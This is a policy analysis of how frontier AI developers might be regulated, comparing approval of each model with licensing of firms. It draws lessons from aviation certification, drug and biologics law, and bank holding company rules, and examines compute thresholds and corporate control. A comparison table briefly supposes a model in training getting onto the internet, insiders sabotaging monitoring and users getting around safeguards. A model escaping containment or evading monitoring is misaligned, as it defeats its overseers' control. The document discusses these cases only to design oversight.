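Model approval also gives regulators a definite point at which they can refuse a release. Supervisors of licensed firms could stop a release too, as bank supervisors can delay a new product, but they would have to decide to object, perhaps with incomplete evidence and after the company has announced a launch date. Slow or timid officials would therefore let a model out under firm licensing but hold it back under model approval. Wrongly holding a model back is usually the less harmful error when the release can't be undone, as when a company publishes a model's weights. Belfield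 would also let regulators ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before release, rather than only approve or refuse.

OpenAI wants a check even earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on the day it announced the Astra delay, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company concedes that these safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings surprises. Its own September safety case had failed for a more ordinary reason, a mistaken belief about the network.

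### Falling costs and the billion-dollar threshold

Approving each model could also cover companies too small or too new to need a firm license. How much this matters depends on how long spending remains a reliable sign of danger.

A Michigan bill uses the same idea as Ball and Ramakrishnan's billion-dollar threshold, with lower numbers. It would cover anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable" because they could miss a small company like China's DeepSeek, which built a hugely influential model. They could also cover large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI spending would mostly exclude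 those large companies, but it could still miss a small developer with an influential model.

The price of running AI models is falling very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on a set of benchmarks has fallen 13-fold a year. In one case, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell 725-fold in under 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the decline at 5-fold to 10-fold a year. These estimates are very useful for judging how many people could afford to misuse a model, but a spending threshold depends on the cost of developing one.

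The evidence on how much computation development requires is rougher. A forum post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, estimates that the amount needed to train a model as good as an existing one falls about 16-fold a year by one average and 60-fold by another. These estimates may overstate the decline because good figures are missing for many proprietary models.

If a model needs $1 billion of computation to train today, and that requirement falls 16-fold a year while chip prices stay the same, another company could match it for about $62 million next year and $4 million the year after. If the requirement fell only 4-fold a year, the cost would reach $62 million in two years. Salaries and failed experiments would raise these sums, perhaps several-fold, but a company could still spend far less than $1 billion. Lowering the threshold to $100 million would keep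 such companies covered for about ten months longer at the faster rate and 20 months longer at the slower one, and would bring in more harmless companies.

By contrast, the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, the research group where Roodman and Bye published their findings. The leading companies will therefore stay well above $1 billion. Spending should remain a good way to identify the frontier but become a worse way to identify everyone who can build something dangerous. If this year's best model could help someone make a biological weapon, companies far behind the frontier might have an equally capable one in two or three years.

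Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection and admit that they have no "very good answer". If only a few companies behind the frontier posed the danger, a second set of rules might cover them. If many did, governments might have to restrict who can possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty, or spend heavily on protecting infrastructure from attack. They think the frontier companies would need special rules even then. That seems right, though those rules wouldn't cover the smaller companies.

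Solving this through model approval is harder than it first appears, because officials still have to find the small company's model. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could once do this fairly easily by seeing who was buying large amounts of computing power, which also let them roughly predict what the resulting model would be able to do, but both advantages are weakening as training methods change. Belfield assumes that frontier training will keep needing enormous amounts of computation, and accepts that the proposals would be much less compelling if large algorithmic improvements removed that need.

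A compute threshold can also cover too many models while missing others it should cover. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites a projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 will by 2030. Developers can also use a large model to produce a small one that behaves much like it, at a fraction of the cost. New York's RAISE Act originally covered some of these smaller models, but the amendments of March 2026 ended that coverage.

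Maldonado would define the frontier by dangerous capabilities, so a startup's model could be included. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that test results don't exist until the developer has built the model. A startup that doesn't want to be regulated also has little reason to run the tests voluntarily.

### Nine failures under each system

The table compares a simple version of each system. Under model approval, a company needs official approval for large training runs and for the release of any model that used a lot of computation or that tests have shown to be dangerous. Officials have no other power over the company. Under firm licensing, companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI need a license. Examiners can inspect them and order changes, but the companies don't need approval for each release.

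| What goes wrong | Approving each model | Licensing the firm |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign government steals a secret training method | Misses it, since no model is awaiting approval | Can prevent it by inspecting security and ordering repairs |
| An insider sabotages the company's monitoring | Misses it unless a model's test results look wrong | Can prevent it by requiring staff vetting, or find it at an inspection |
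| Executives quietly abolish a safety check | Misses it until the next application, if not longer | Can find it at the next inspection and order the check restored |
| A model in training gets onto the internet | Can suspend that run afterward | Can require better containment beforehand, and stop all similar work afterward |
| Two approved models become dangerous together | Misses it unless reviewers tested the pair | Can find it while the models are in use and restrict the combination |
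| A company uses an unreleased model to build the next one | Sees nothing until the next large run | Can limit that use while it is going on |
| Users get around a released model's safeguards | Misses it unless officials can withdraw approval | Can order repairs after release |
| A careful company's model can help make biological weapons | Can refuse release if tests reveal the danger | Can delay release, but only if examiners see the results and act in time |
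| A startup cheaply builds a dangerous model | Can refuse release if someone tests the model first | Misses it, because the startup needs no license |

Licensing the firm does better in seven rows, but that count means little because the last two rows may describe the worst outcomes. A single model with published weights could do more harm than years of poor management. Licensing the firm also depends more on the quality of the officials. The entry "Can find it at an inspection" assumes examiners who know where to look and managers who don't deceive them. A rule that no model is released without a signature is easier to enforce, even if the person signing has learned little from the tests.

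The two approaches are closer on weapons than the table row suggests. Examiners with access to a firm's internal documents might see an alarming result weeks before the firm applied to release the model. They could have the model locked down immediately, which matters because it could be stolen before release. A reviewer at the release stage would still be waiting for the application.

### Combining the two

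SB 53 already combines the two approaches in a small way. A developer comes under the law by training a model above the compute threshold, and the duties then fall on the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this kind of combination could be a sensible intermediate step toward a law based on companies alone. A license could work the same way, so that a company that trained one sufficiently large model would need permission to operate as a frontier developer. This would still have the problems of counting computation, but officials would at least see the company's security and internal use of its models.

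A fuller combination would license the large developers and also require approval for a few decisions that are hard to reverse, such as publishing a model's weights or releasing a model with a new and dangerous capability. Smaller companies would not need a license, but would need approval for a model that tests had shown to be dangerous. Regulators in aviation and medicine already approve both products and organizations. If examiners had recently inspected a developer's security, the officials reviewing its next model could rely on the examiners' findings and concentrate on the model.

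Delay would probably be the biggest drawback of approving each model. When AI first reaches a given level of performance, the price of that performance falls about 66 percent in a quarter, according to Roodman and Bye, who suggest that developers may briefly be able to charge a premium before competitors catch up. A bank applies for its charter once, but a developer would have to wait for approval of every model. If each wait lasted 120 days, the OCC's target for deciding on a charter, the price of what the model offered would fall by roughly three-quarters in the meantime. The loss would be smaller if the same rule held back every competitor, but foreign companies might not have to wait.

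Two systems would also need more people who understand frontier models, and governments already have too few. Developers would send much of the same evidence to two sets of officials, who might disagree about it. Worse, each set might rely on the other. In a case like OpenAI's, the officials approving the run would read that the model had no internet access and might assume that the examiners supervising the company had checked, while the examiners might leave the check to those officials. A law that created both jobs would have to specify which officials test the network.

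## Why do aviation and medicine approve both the product and the organization?

An airliner can crash because engineers designed it badly, a factory built it wrongly, or an airline neglected it. Regulators who approved only designs would have no power over the factory or the airline. Aviation law therefore requires separate permissions for the design, the factory and the airline, and medicines law treats drugs and the plants that make them in much the same way.

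### Aviation's separate certificates

In the United States, a company with a new airliner first needs a type certificate, which is the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of the design. The company submits drawings, calculations and test results to show that the design meets published standards. One standard requires that a failure that would destroy the airplane be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean a chance of less than one in a billion per hour of flight.

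The manufacturer also needs a production certificate. Before issuing one, the FAA examines the company's quality system, including how it checks suppliers' parts and handles work that doesn't match the approved design. A record attached to the certificate lists the models the company may build. Each finished airplane then gets its own airworthiness certificate.

An airline needs an air carrier certificate. The FAA reviews its managers, manuals, crew training and maintenance, and observes test flights that carry no paying passengers. The Department of Transportation separately assesses whether the airline is competent, has enough money and is willing to obey the rules.

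Europe also licenses the company that designs the aircraft. To get a type certificate for an airliner, a company must normally hold a design organization approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. The agency checks the engineers' qualifications and procedures, and whether someone independent verifies their claims that the design meets the standards. An approved company can make minor design changes without asking the agency. The United States has no equivalent license. Instead, the FAA delegates certification work to a unit of the manufacturer's own employees.

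| Permission | What officials examine | What happens if the holder loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design | No airplane of that design can fly, whoever owns it |
| Production certificate | The manufacturer's quality system | Existing airplanes keep flying, but new ones need much closer official inspection |
| Airworthiness certificate | One finished airplane | That airplane stays on the ground |
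| Air carrier certificate | The airline's managers, training and maintenance | The airline stops flying, but others can use the same model |
| Design organization approval (Europe) | The design company's staff and procedures | The company can't approve its own minor changes, and its type certificates are at risk |

Officials don't always withdraw the permission that matches the fault. In 1979 an engine tore off a DC-10 in Chicago, and 273 people died. The FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate, grounding the U.S. fleet for five weeks. Investigators traced the damage to a shortcut the airline's mechanics had used when removing engines, though they also criticized the design as vulnerable to such damage.

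### The 737 MAX and delegated certification

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. It forced down a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people. Maintenance errors contributed to the first crash, but the approved design let one false reading endanger the airplane.

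An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. Different officials had received fragments of information about the program. The House Transportation Committee's investigation, published in September 2020, found that Boeing employees had discussed how to describe MCAS in 2013 because they worried that calling it a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training.

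The committee also criticized Boeing for assuming that pilots would react correctly within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. One Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. The one-in-a-billion standard is reliable only if the assumptions behind the calculation are sound, and Boeing employees were making and checking many of those assumptions. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39 percent of responding employees who did work on the FAA's behalf said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

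Congress kept delegation but restricted it. A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gives the FAA a say over which of their employees do its work, and penalizes supervisors who interfere with those employees. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features. An expert panel that the law created reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized the unit to make retaliation harder, but managers could still retaliate, for example through decisions about pay.

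The FAA has since done more of the work itself. It approved the MAX 7, a smaller version, in August 2026 after almost a decade of review. According to FAA (2026), its staff performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, pilots' reactions and other safety-critical matters, and required changes to the flight-control software and the crew's warning system. The FAA approved the larger MAX 10 on October 20. That approval started deadlines for safety upgrades to American-registered airplanes, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026).

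### The missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed through about 14,800 feet. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening where some versions of the airplane have an exit. Eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), traced the cause to Boeing's factory.

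Boeing's inspectors had found five faulty rivets next to the plug. To reach them, workers removed the four bolts that held the plug in place and opened it. Boeing's rules required them to create a removal record, which would have listed the steps for putting everything back and required an inspection, but nobody created one. The next day, when no one with experience of the task was on duty, someone closed the plug without the bolts. Over about three months of flights, the plug moved upward by fractions of an inch, which a routine preflight check would not have revealed.

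This was a production failure. The FAA grounded 171 airplanes of the same model, and inspectors found the bolts in place on every one they checked. A design review could not have found the problem, and the government's final check of the airplane did not find it. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so FAA staff must have certified this one.

The best chance of preventing the accident was to fix the removal procedure, which both Boeing and the FAA knew was troublesome. The procedure ran to more than 50 pages and contained many exceptions, with too little guidance on when to use them. Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times in ten years. Between 2018 and 2023, Boeing disclosed nine compliance cases involving the procedure and the FAA raised another seven. The FAA accepted Boeing's corrective actions each time, but the problem persisted.

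In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors completed 76 audits at the factory and recorded 68 alleged violations. None of the 68 specifically mentioned the removal instructions, and only one audit examined the whole quality system. The FAA could not easily tell from its record systems that the same problem kept recurring. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA" (*Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, 2025).

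Boeing did have a voluntary safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards and checking that the remedies work. It had begun a review of removals in June 2023, three months before the workers opened the plug. But the FAA did not inspect the system, and most of the inspectors the NTSB interviewed had not been trained to do so. Federal rules will make such a system mandatory for Boeing in 2027.

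### Giving Boeing its authority back

After the blowout, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 airplanes a month. The limit let the agency put pressure on the company without stopping the factory or permanently grounding sound airplanes. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in 2025 and backed an increase to 47 in May 2026 (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*).

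The return of delegation was more unusual because the FAA tested it first. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 airplanes in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Over eight months, the findings about production quality were comparable regardless of who issued the certificates. The FAA gave this as its basis for restoring Boeing's full authority on July 20, 2026 (FAA, 2026).

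Regulators seldom run such a direct comparison before trusting a company, and AI regulators could copy it by having a developer's staff and outside testers take turns evaluating its models. But the Boeing comparison took place while the company was under exceptional scrutiny and knew which weeks were its own. It also compared the final stage of production, where the FAA itself had failed to notice the missing bolts. The stronger argument for delegation is that, according to the FAA, it will free inspectors to watch the assembly line.

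The FAA probably does not have enough inspectors. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) found that FAA managers had asked to expand Boeing's delegated functions without knowing that investigations into undue pressure were under way. In March 2026 the department's deputy inspector general told Congress that staff shortages made it hard to complete required inspections, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026). In November the inspector general's office opened an audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

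### Medicines and the factories that make them

A drug company in the European Union needs a marketing authorization for each medicine. Whoever makes the medicine there needs a manufacturing authorization, which requires suitable premises, equipment and staff. The manufacturer must also have a "qualified person" who certifies every batch before sale.

American law handles more of this through the drug's approval. The application names the factories, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can inspect them before deciding and refuse approval if they are inadequate. Most drug factories don't need a separate federal license, but they must register and accept inspections. The law treats a drug as "adulterated" if the factory broke good manufacturing practice rules, even if nobody finds a defect in the drug, because testing a sterile vial generally destroys it and a few samples won't reveal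 one contaminated vial among many thousands.

A sanction against a factory can do serious harm even when it is justified. In October 2004 Britain's medicines regulator suspended the American company Chiron's license to make flu vaccine at its Liverpool plant, where some batches had been contaminated. The United States lost about half the vaccine it expected for that winter. The vaccine's American approval was still valid, but no other factory could replace the supply in time.

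### Why the US merged its two licenses for biologics

Biologics, such as vaccines and antitoxins, are medicines made from living things. In 1901, 13 children in St. Louis died after treatment with a diphtheria antitoxin contaminated with tetanus. Congress responded the next year by requiring makers of biologics to hold licenses. Chemists could not yet establish exactly what a vial contained, so officials had to control where and how companies made the product. For much of the 20th century, a company needed one license for the product and another for the establishment that made it.

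By the 1990s, requiring separate product and establishment licenses for biologics had become wasteful. The two applications repeated much of the same information, and the establishment license made it harder for a small biotechnology company to use someone else's factory. Scientists could also analyze many of the newer products much more precisely. The FDA dropped the establishment license for certain biotechnology products in 1996, and a 1997 law provided for a single license for all biologics.

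The merger eliminated the second application, but the FDA must still find that the facility meets its standards and that the product is safe, pure and potent before granting the single license. A frontier AI model has more in common with an antitoxin of 1902 than with a modern biotechnology drug, because tests of the finished model reveal only part of what it might do. That favors close oversight of the developer, though the history of biologics also suggests that officials should be able to do it without requiring two applications.

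### The FDA's attempt to vet software companies

In 2017 the FDA began a precertification pilot that came close to licensing software firms. Software that counts as a medical device, such as an app that helps diagnose a disease, may change every few weeks, while the FDA's rules date from 1976. The pilot explored whether a company that had shown it developed software well could get a shorter review for its products. pharmaphorum's *FDA drops PreCert report, new digital health guidances* (2022) describes the idea as certifying companies and their internal processes instead of individual devices and apps.

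Nine companies took part, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and Verily. FDA staff carried out an "excellence appraisal" of each company's development, testing, security and complaint handling. A product would then get a streamlined review, and the company would monitor how it performed in use. To test the approach, the FDA re-examined applications it had already decided and prepared mock applications to compare with real ones under review. All real products still went through the ordinary process.

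The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) reports disappointing results. The pilot had only nine companies because the FDA would have needed special clearance to collect the same information from ten or more. It also covered only one route to market, so few products were eligible. The agency could not require participants to provide more than existing law demanded, and it concluded that the program was impractical without new legislation. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* notes that at least one expert had warned of this early on.

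Some of the problems would have remained under a better law. The FDA had begun its appraisals without fixed criteria, to avoid constraining the design too early, and the results were too vague to support decisions. Short summaries of an appraisal left reviewers with more questions than answers, especially those who had not taken part. Those reviewers needed either a plain statement that the company had passed or the full details. The FDA learned more from records of how well a company's processes worked, such as defects and software updates the company had to reverse, than from the written procedures alone.

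Most important for AI, the FDA could not yet identify even a group of low-risk devices for which appraising the company would be enough. For moderate-risk devices in general, it found that appraisals could not replace reviews of each device's clinical performance and cybersecurity, though they could shorten reviews by covering whatever was common to all of a company's products. The pilot was small and never tested whether the appraised companies made safer software, so it is weak evidence about how well firm licensing works. But it suggests that vetting developers should supplement testing their most dangerous models.

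### What carries over to AI

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, has studied why approval works for drugs. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue that required tests and a regulator's power to reject a product strengthen each other, because a company tests more and with greater care when its sales depend on the result.

The arrangement depends on conditions that frontier AI only partly meets. Officials must be able to define the product they are approving. A drug's molecule stays the same, so researchers can pool results from thousands of patients, but AI models change so often that test results for one version may not hold for the next. An unreleased model also poses a risk that a drug shelved after failed trials does not, because the model is worth stealing.

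Officials must also know which harms to look for. Doctors have spent decades studying how drugs damage the liver and can estimate the risk. Carpenter and Ezell point out that AI may cause harms nobody has imagined, and that experts who attack a model to find its flaws tend to test for harms they have already thought of. Banking regulators' stress tests before 2008 had the same weakness, because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation could supply some of what is missing, and they don't conclude that approval is impossible for AI.

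The production certificate has no close counterpart in AI. It mainly exists to ensure that each airplane matches the approved design, but a developer can copy a model exactly. Mistakes are more likely in the systems around the model, such as the network controls that failed at OpenAI in September.

Europe's design organization approval would be easier to adapt. Regulators examine a company's ability to design safely and then allow it to make minor changes without a new review, which would suit developers that change their models constantly. But if developers decide which changes are minor, they would have reasons to understate a change to avoid a long review, much as Boeing's employees had reasons to make MCAS sound like a small extension of something familiar. A law could reduce this problem by always treating certain changes as major, such as giving a model new access to outside systems.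 Officials could also check a sample of the changes that developers classify as minor.

Governments short of AI experts may be tempted to delegate to the developers' own staff, as the FAA does with aircraft manufacturers. The FRONTIER Act would use outside organizations instead, so the assessors would not be the developer's employees, although each developer would still choose and retain its own assessor. The 2020 aviation law's rule about checking assumptions before delegating would be hard to apply to frontier AI, because so many of the important assumptions are new that officials who followed the rule strictly could delegate little.

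Approving products can also influence how a company behaves overall. Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug companies make more money from new products than old ones, so even a profitable company wants to stay on good terms with the regulator that will decide on its next drug. Frontier developers replace their models every few months, so they would have at least as strong a reason to maintain that relationship. The reason would be weaker for a company that was close to bankruptcy or planned to release only one model. Boeing's employees played down MCAS even though the company needed the FAA's approval for every future airliner.

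## Which company in a group or partnership should hold the license?

An FAA production certificate names one manufacturer, and that company usually employs the workers and runs the factory. But in frontier AI, one company may train a model on computers that a second company owns, while a third sells it to the public and a nonprofit appoints the board. If only the company that trains the model held the license, an unlicensed parent could overrule it. If only the parent held it, AI examiners might have to supervise the parent's unrelated businesses, such as building rockets.

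AI licensing could follow banking, where the bank holds the charter and any company that controls the bank needs separate approval and is itself supervised. The company that trains the models would hold the main license, whoever controls it would need approval, and partners that only supply computers would have a few specific duties. This approach depends on establishing who controls the developer.

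### Who controls the leading developers

| Developer | Company that trains the models | Who controls it | Main suppliers of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Microsoft, Oracle and others |
| Google DeepMind | A division of Google, with a British company inside it | Alphabet, Google's parent | Google |
| xAI | A business within SpaceX | SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls | Mostly its own data centers |
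| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC, a public benefit corporation | Its founders, through a special share | Amazon, Google and others |

OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. Microsoft is its largest shareholder, with 27 percent, but the OpenAI Foundation, with 26 percent, appoints the board (Pritchard, 2026, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*). The foundation kept control after OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that $26.8 billion of the foundation's holdings are rights to shares, so its percentage could change. A stock market listing could also change it, and OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).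 Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft can use OpenAI's models until 2032, so a license that bound only OpenAI would not cover Microsoft's use of them.

Alphabet owns nearly everything Google DeepMind needs, including the chips and the products that use its models. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, putting a frontier developer and a rocket manufacturer under the same management.

Anthropic has no corporate parent. It is a Delaware corporation (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026) and applied in October to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company through their Class F share. With the employees' support, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was created to protect the company's mission, but the trust will take over once enough founders leave. Control of Anthropic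 could therefore change without anyone selling a share, and a license should require the company to report any such change.

### How bank law tests for control

Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a company controls a bank if it can vote 25 percent or more of any class of the bank's voting shares or choose a majority of its directors. The Federal Reserve can also find that a company with a smaller stake has a "controlling influence" over the bank's management.

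The foundation controls OpenAI under these tests because it chooses the directors. Microsoft's 27 percent stake is above the numerical threshold, but that threshold counts only shares that carry a vote for directors. If Microsoft's shares don't carry that vote, officials would need other evidence of a controlling influence.

In 2020 the Fed adopted a sliding scale for harder cases. The Fed presumes that an investor with 5 percent of the votes controls a bank if business between the two makes up at least 10 percent of the bank's revenue or expenses. For an investor with 15 percent of the votes, the threshold drops to 2 percent. The investor can try to rebut the presumption.

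Cloud companies would easily meet the second half of that test, since computing is usually a frontier developer's largest expense. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. But a supplier with no votes would fall outside the scale, however much the developer depended on it. An AI law could treat that dependence as evidence of control, though it would go too far if it made Amazon answerable for how Anthropic trains its models. The law could instead give Amazon a narrower duty to guard the weights in its data centers and let examiners into those facilities.

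### What bank law requires of the parent

Under consolidated supervision, the Fed examines the holding company as well as the bank and considers the risks of all the group's businesses together. An AI supervisor with the same power could find out whether a parent company had cut its developer's security budget, or whether an executive at the parent had set a release date over the objections of the developer's safety staff.

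A bank's parent must also be ready to support the bank financially. In 1990 a federal appeals court held that the Fed could not force MCorp, a failing Texas holding company, to put funds into its banks. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside the next year because the lower courts had lacked jurisdiction, and Congress wrote the duty into law in 2010. An AI developer's models would still be worth stealing if the developer ran out of money, so its parent could have a similar duty to keep paying for security.

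Bank law also limits dealings between a bank and its affiliates, meaning companies under common control with it, to stop a group from draining the insured bank to rescue its other businesses. A bank's loans to any one affiliate, along with similar transactions, generally can't exceed 10 percent of its capital, or 20 percent for all affiliates combined, and the loans need collateral. An AI developer's weights and training methods are more dangerous than its cash, so the equivalent rule would require the developer to get an examiner's consent before copying them to an unlicensed affiliate.

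Bank law generally bars a bank's parent from running unrelated businesses, which keeps the supervisor's job manageable. That rule would be hard to apply to AI because it would force Alphabet and SpaceX to sell either their AI businesses or nearly everything else. Congress compromised in 2010 for a few commercial companies that already owned savings institutions. The Fed can require such a company to put its financial activities under an intermediate holding company, which the Fed supervises. SpaceX could likewise put its AI staff, weights and data centers in one subsidiary. Examiners would supervise that subsidiary closely and look at the rest of SpaceX only where it gave the subsidiary orders, money or access to its systems.

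### BCCI and the missing supervisor

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), founded in 1972, shows what can happen when each supervisor sees only part of a group. A holding company in Luxembourg owned two main banks, one in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands, while senior managers worked in London. Luxembourg's regulator had no authority over the holding company, and the group did almost all its business outside Luxembourg. Until 1987 the two banks also had different auditors, which made it easier to hide bad loans by moving them from one bank to the other.

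American officials tried to keep BCCI out of a Washington banking company, later called First American. In 1981 the Fed let a group of Middle Eastern investors buy the company after their lawyers assured the Fed that BCCI would not control it. But BCCI had secretly financed the purchase and used the investors as fronts, so the Fed applied a sensible test of control to false information.

Regulators in several countries jointly shut down BCCI, which had more than a million depositors, on July 5, 1991, after its auditors reported massive fraud. Lawmakers concluded that the bank's structure had made the fraud much easier. Since December 1991, a foreign bank that wants to open an American office has generally had to show that its home country supervises the whole group. A 1995 European directive required regulators to refuse a license if a bank's links with other companies would prevent effective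 supervision. A consolidated supervisor might not have prevented BCCI's collapse, because people determined to lie could have lied to that supervisor too. A British inquiry also criticized the Bank of England for failing to pursue warnings it had received.

An AI group could end up with a similar structure for innocent reasons. It might have researchers in London, a parent company in California and a data center in a Gulf state. British examiners could interview the researchers but might have no right to see the records of the training run. Officials in the Gulf state could inspect the data center but might not know what its computers were doing.

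### How AI laws count a group's companies

AI laws and bills in the United States count affiliates mainly to measure a developer's size. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how New York's RAISE Act replaced its test of computing costs with a revenue test that includes affiliates' revenue.

| Definition | Size needed | Affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | Over $1 billion of AI research spending last year, or planned for this year | Not mentioned |
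| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Over $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending in 36 months | Counted, though the definition has a gap |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Over $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending in 36 months | Counted, with the same gap |
| SB 53 | Over $500 million of revenue last year | Counted, but "control" is undefined |
| RAISE Act | Over $500 million of revenue last year | Counted, but "control" is undefined |

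Except in the sample clause, a developer must also have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations.

A revenue test can miss a laboratory that spends billions on research, sells nothing and has no affiliate with sales. The sample clause would cover such a laboratory, but the FRONTIER Act would not treat it as large, because a developer must meet both the revenue and the spending tests. The July 22 text from the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Under Secretary administering the act raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if cheaper training made smaller companies dangerous.

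The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines an affiliate as a company that "directly or indirectly" controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same wording. Neither law specifies how large a stake amounts to control. Section 1470 of California's banking law (Public.Law, *Financial Code section 1470*) defines an affiliate in almost the same way but also refers to a definition of control. Legislators could add a similar reference to the AI laws in one sentence.

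Every relationship listed in the FRONTIER Act's definition of "affiliate" involves control "through an intermediary", so on a literal reading a parent that owns its developer directly is not an affiliate. A court might well read the definition more broadly, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding "directly or".

These gaps make little difference to whether today's leading companies count as "large", because their own revenue and spending are so high. The gaps matter more for newer groups, and for deciding which company has the duties. Under all three measures, an affiliate's money can make a developer "large" without making the affiliate a developer. A sister company that stores the weights but has never trained a frontier model would therefore have no duties, so a licensing law would need to give examiners access to that company too.

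### What happens when a training team moves

Suppose a company called Northgate sells AI services and has annual revenue of $3 billion. It directly owns Northgate Labs, which has no revenue and spends $1.4 billion a year on AI research. Labs trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, 0.8 × 10^26 for initial training and 0.4 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning.

Northgate then moves the reinforcement learning team, which costs $600 million a year, to a new subsidiary called Northgate Research. Labs does the initial training for the next model of the same size, and Research does the rest.

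| Definition | Before the move | After a full year |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | Labs is covered, at $1.4 billion | Neither is covered, at $800 million and $600 million |
| SB 53 | Labs is a large developer | Northgate's revenue still counts, but it is unclear whether either subsidiary is the developer of the new model |

SB 53 is unclear in this case because it combines affiliates' revenue but does not clearly combine their computation. The new model is still a frontier model, since the law counts the original training and later modifications together. But a frontier developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold, and neither subsidiary alone used that much on the new model. Labs would remain a frontier developer because of its first model, but a group that had split the work from the start could argue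 that it had no frontier developer. The RAISE Act makes that argument harder by defining "person" to include a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert".

Ball and Ramakrishnan recognize that companies might divide their spending to avoid regulation. They reply that courts and agencies can already deal with this, for example by "piercing the veil", in which a court disregards the legal separation between a company and its owner. They also expect evasion to be obvious when there are so few frontier companies. They are probably right about crude attempts, but courts usually pierce the veil only after serious abuse, and Northgate might have moved the team for tax reasons. It must also be clear before training starts which company needs the license. The statute should add together the spending and computation of every company under common control, and require the group to name one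 company to hold the license.

The FRONTIER Act's gap could also change the same group's federal duties. Labs would spend $4.2 billion over 36 months before the move. If Northgate's $9 billion of revenue counted, Labs would be a large developer. If the Act didn't count direct parents, Labs would have no revenue and would drop to the lowest tier, with no federal duty to adopt a safety framework.

### Acquisitions, joint ventures and foreign parents

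A company can take over a developer without buying its shares. In 2024 Microsoft paid Inflection, an AI startup, about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and hired most of its staff, including its chief executive. Britain's competition authority treated the hiring and the model license together as a merger, but cleared the deal. A licensing law would also have to treat such deals as mergers, or an unlicensed company could acquire a developer's people and technology while the regulatory license stayed with the developer.

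New York makes large developers refile their disclosure statements when ownership of a frontier model changes, but doesn't let officials veto the new owner. The statement must list anyone who owns 5 percent or more of a private developer, or 50 percent or more of a public one. If OpenAI went public and the foundation and Microsoft kept stakes near today's levels, it would not have to name either of them. New York would lose little information, because securities filings would still reveal both owners. But a regulator that approved owners would need a much lower threshold for public companies.

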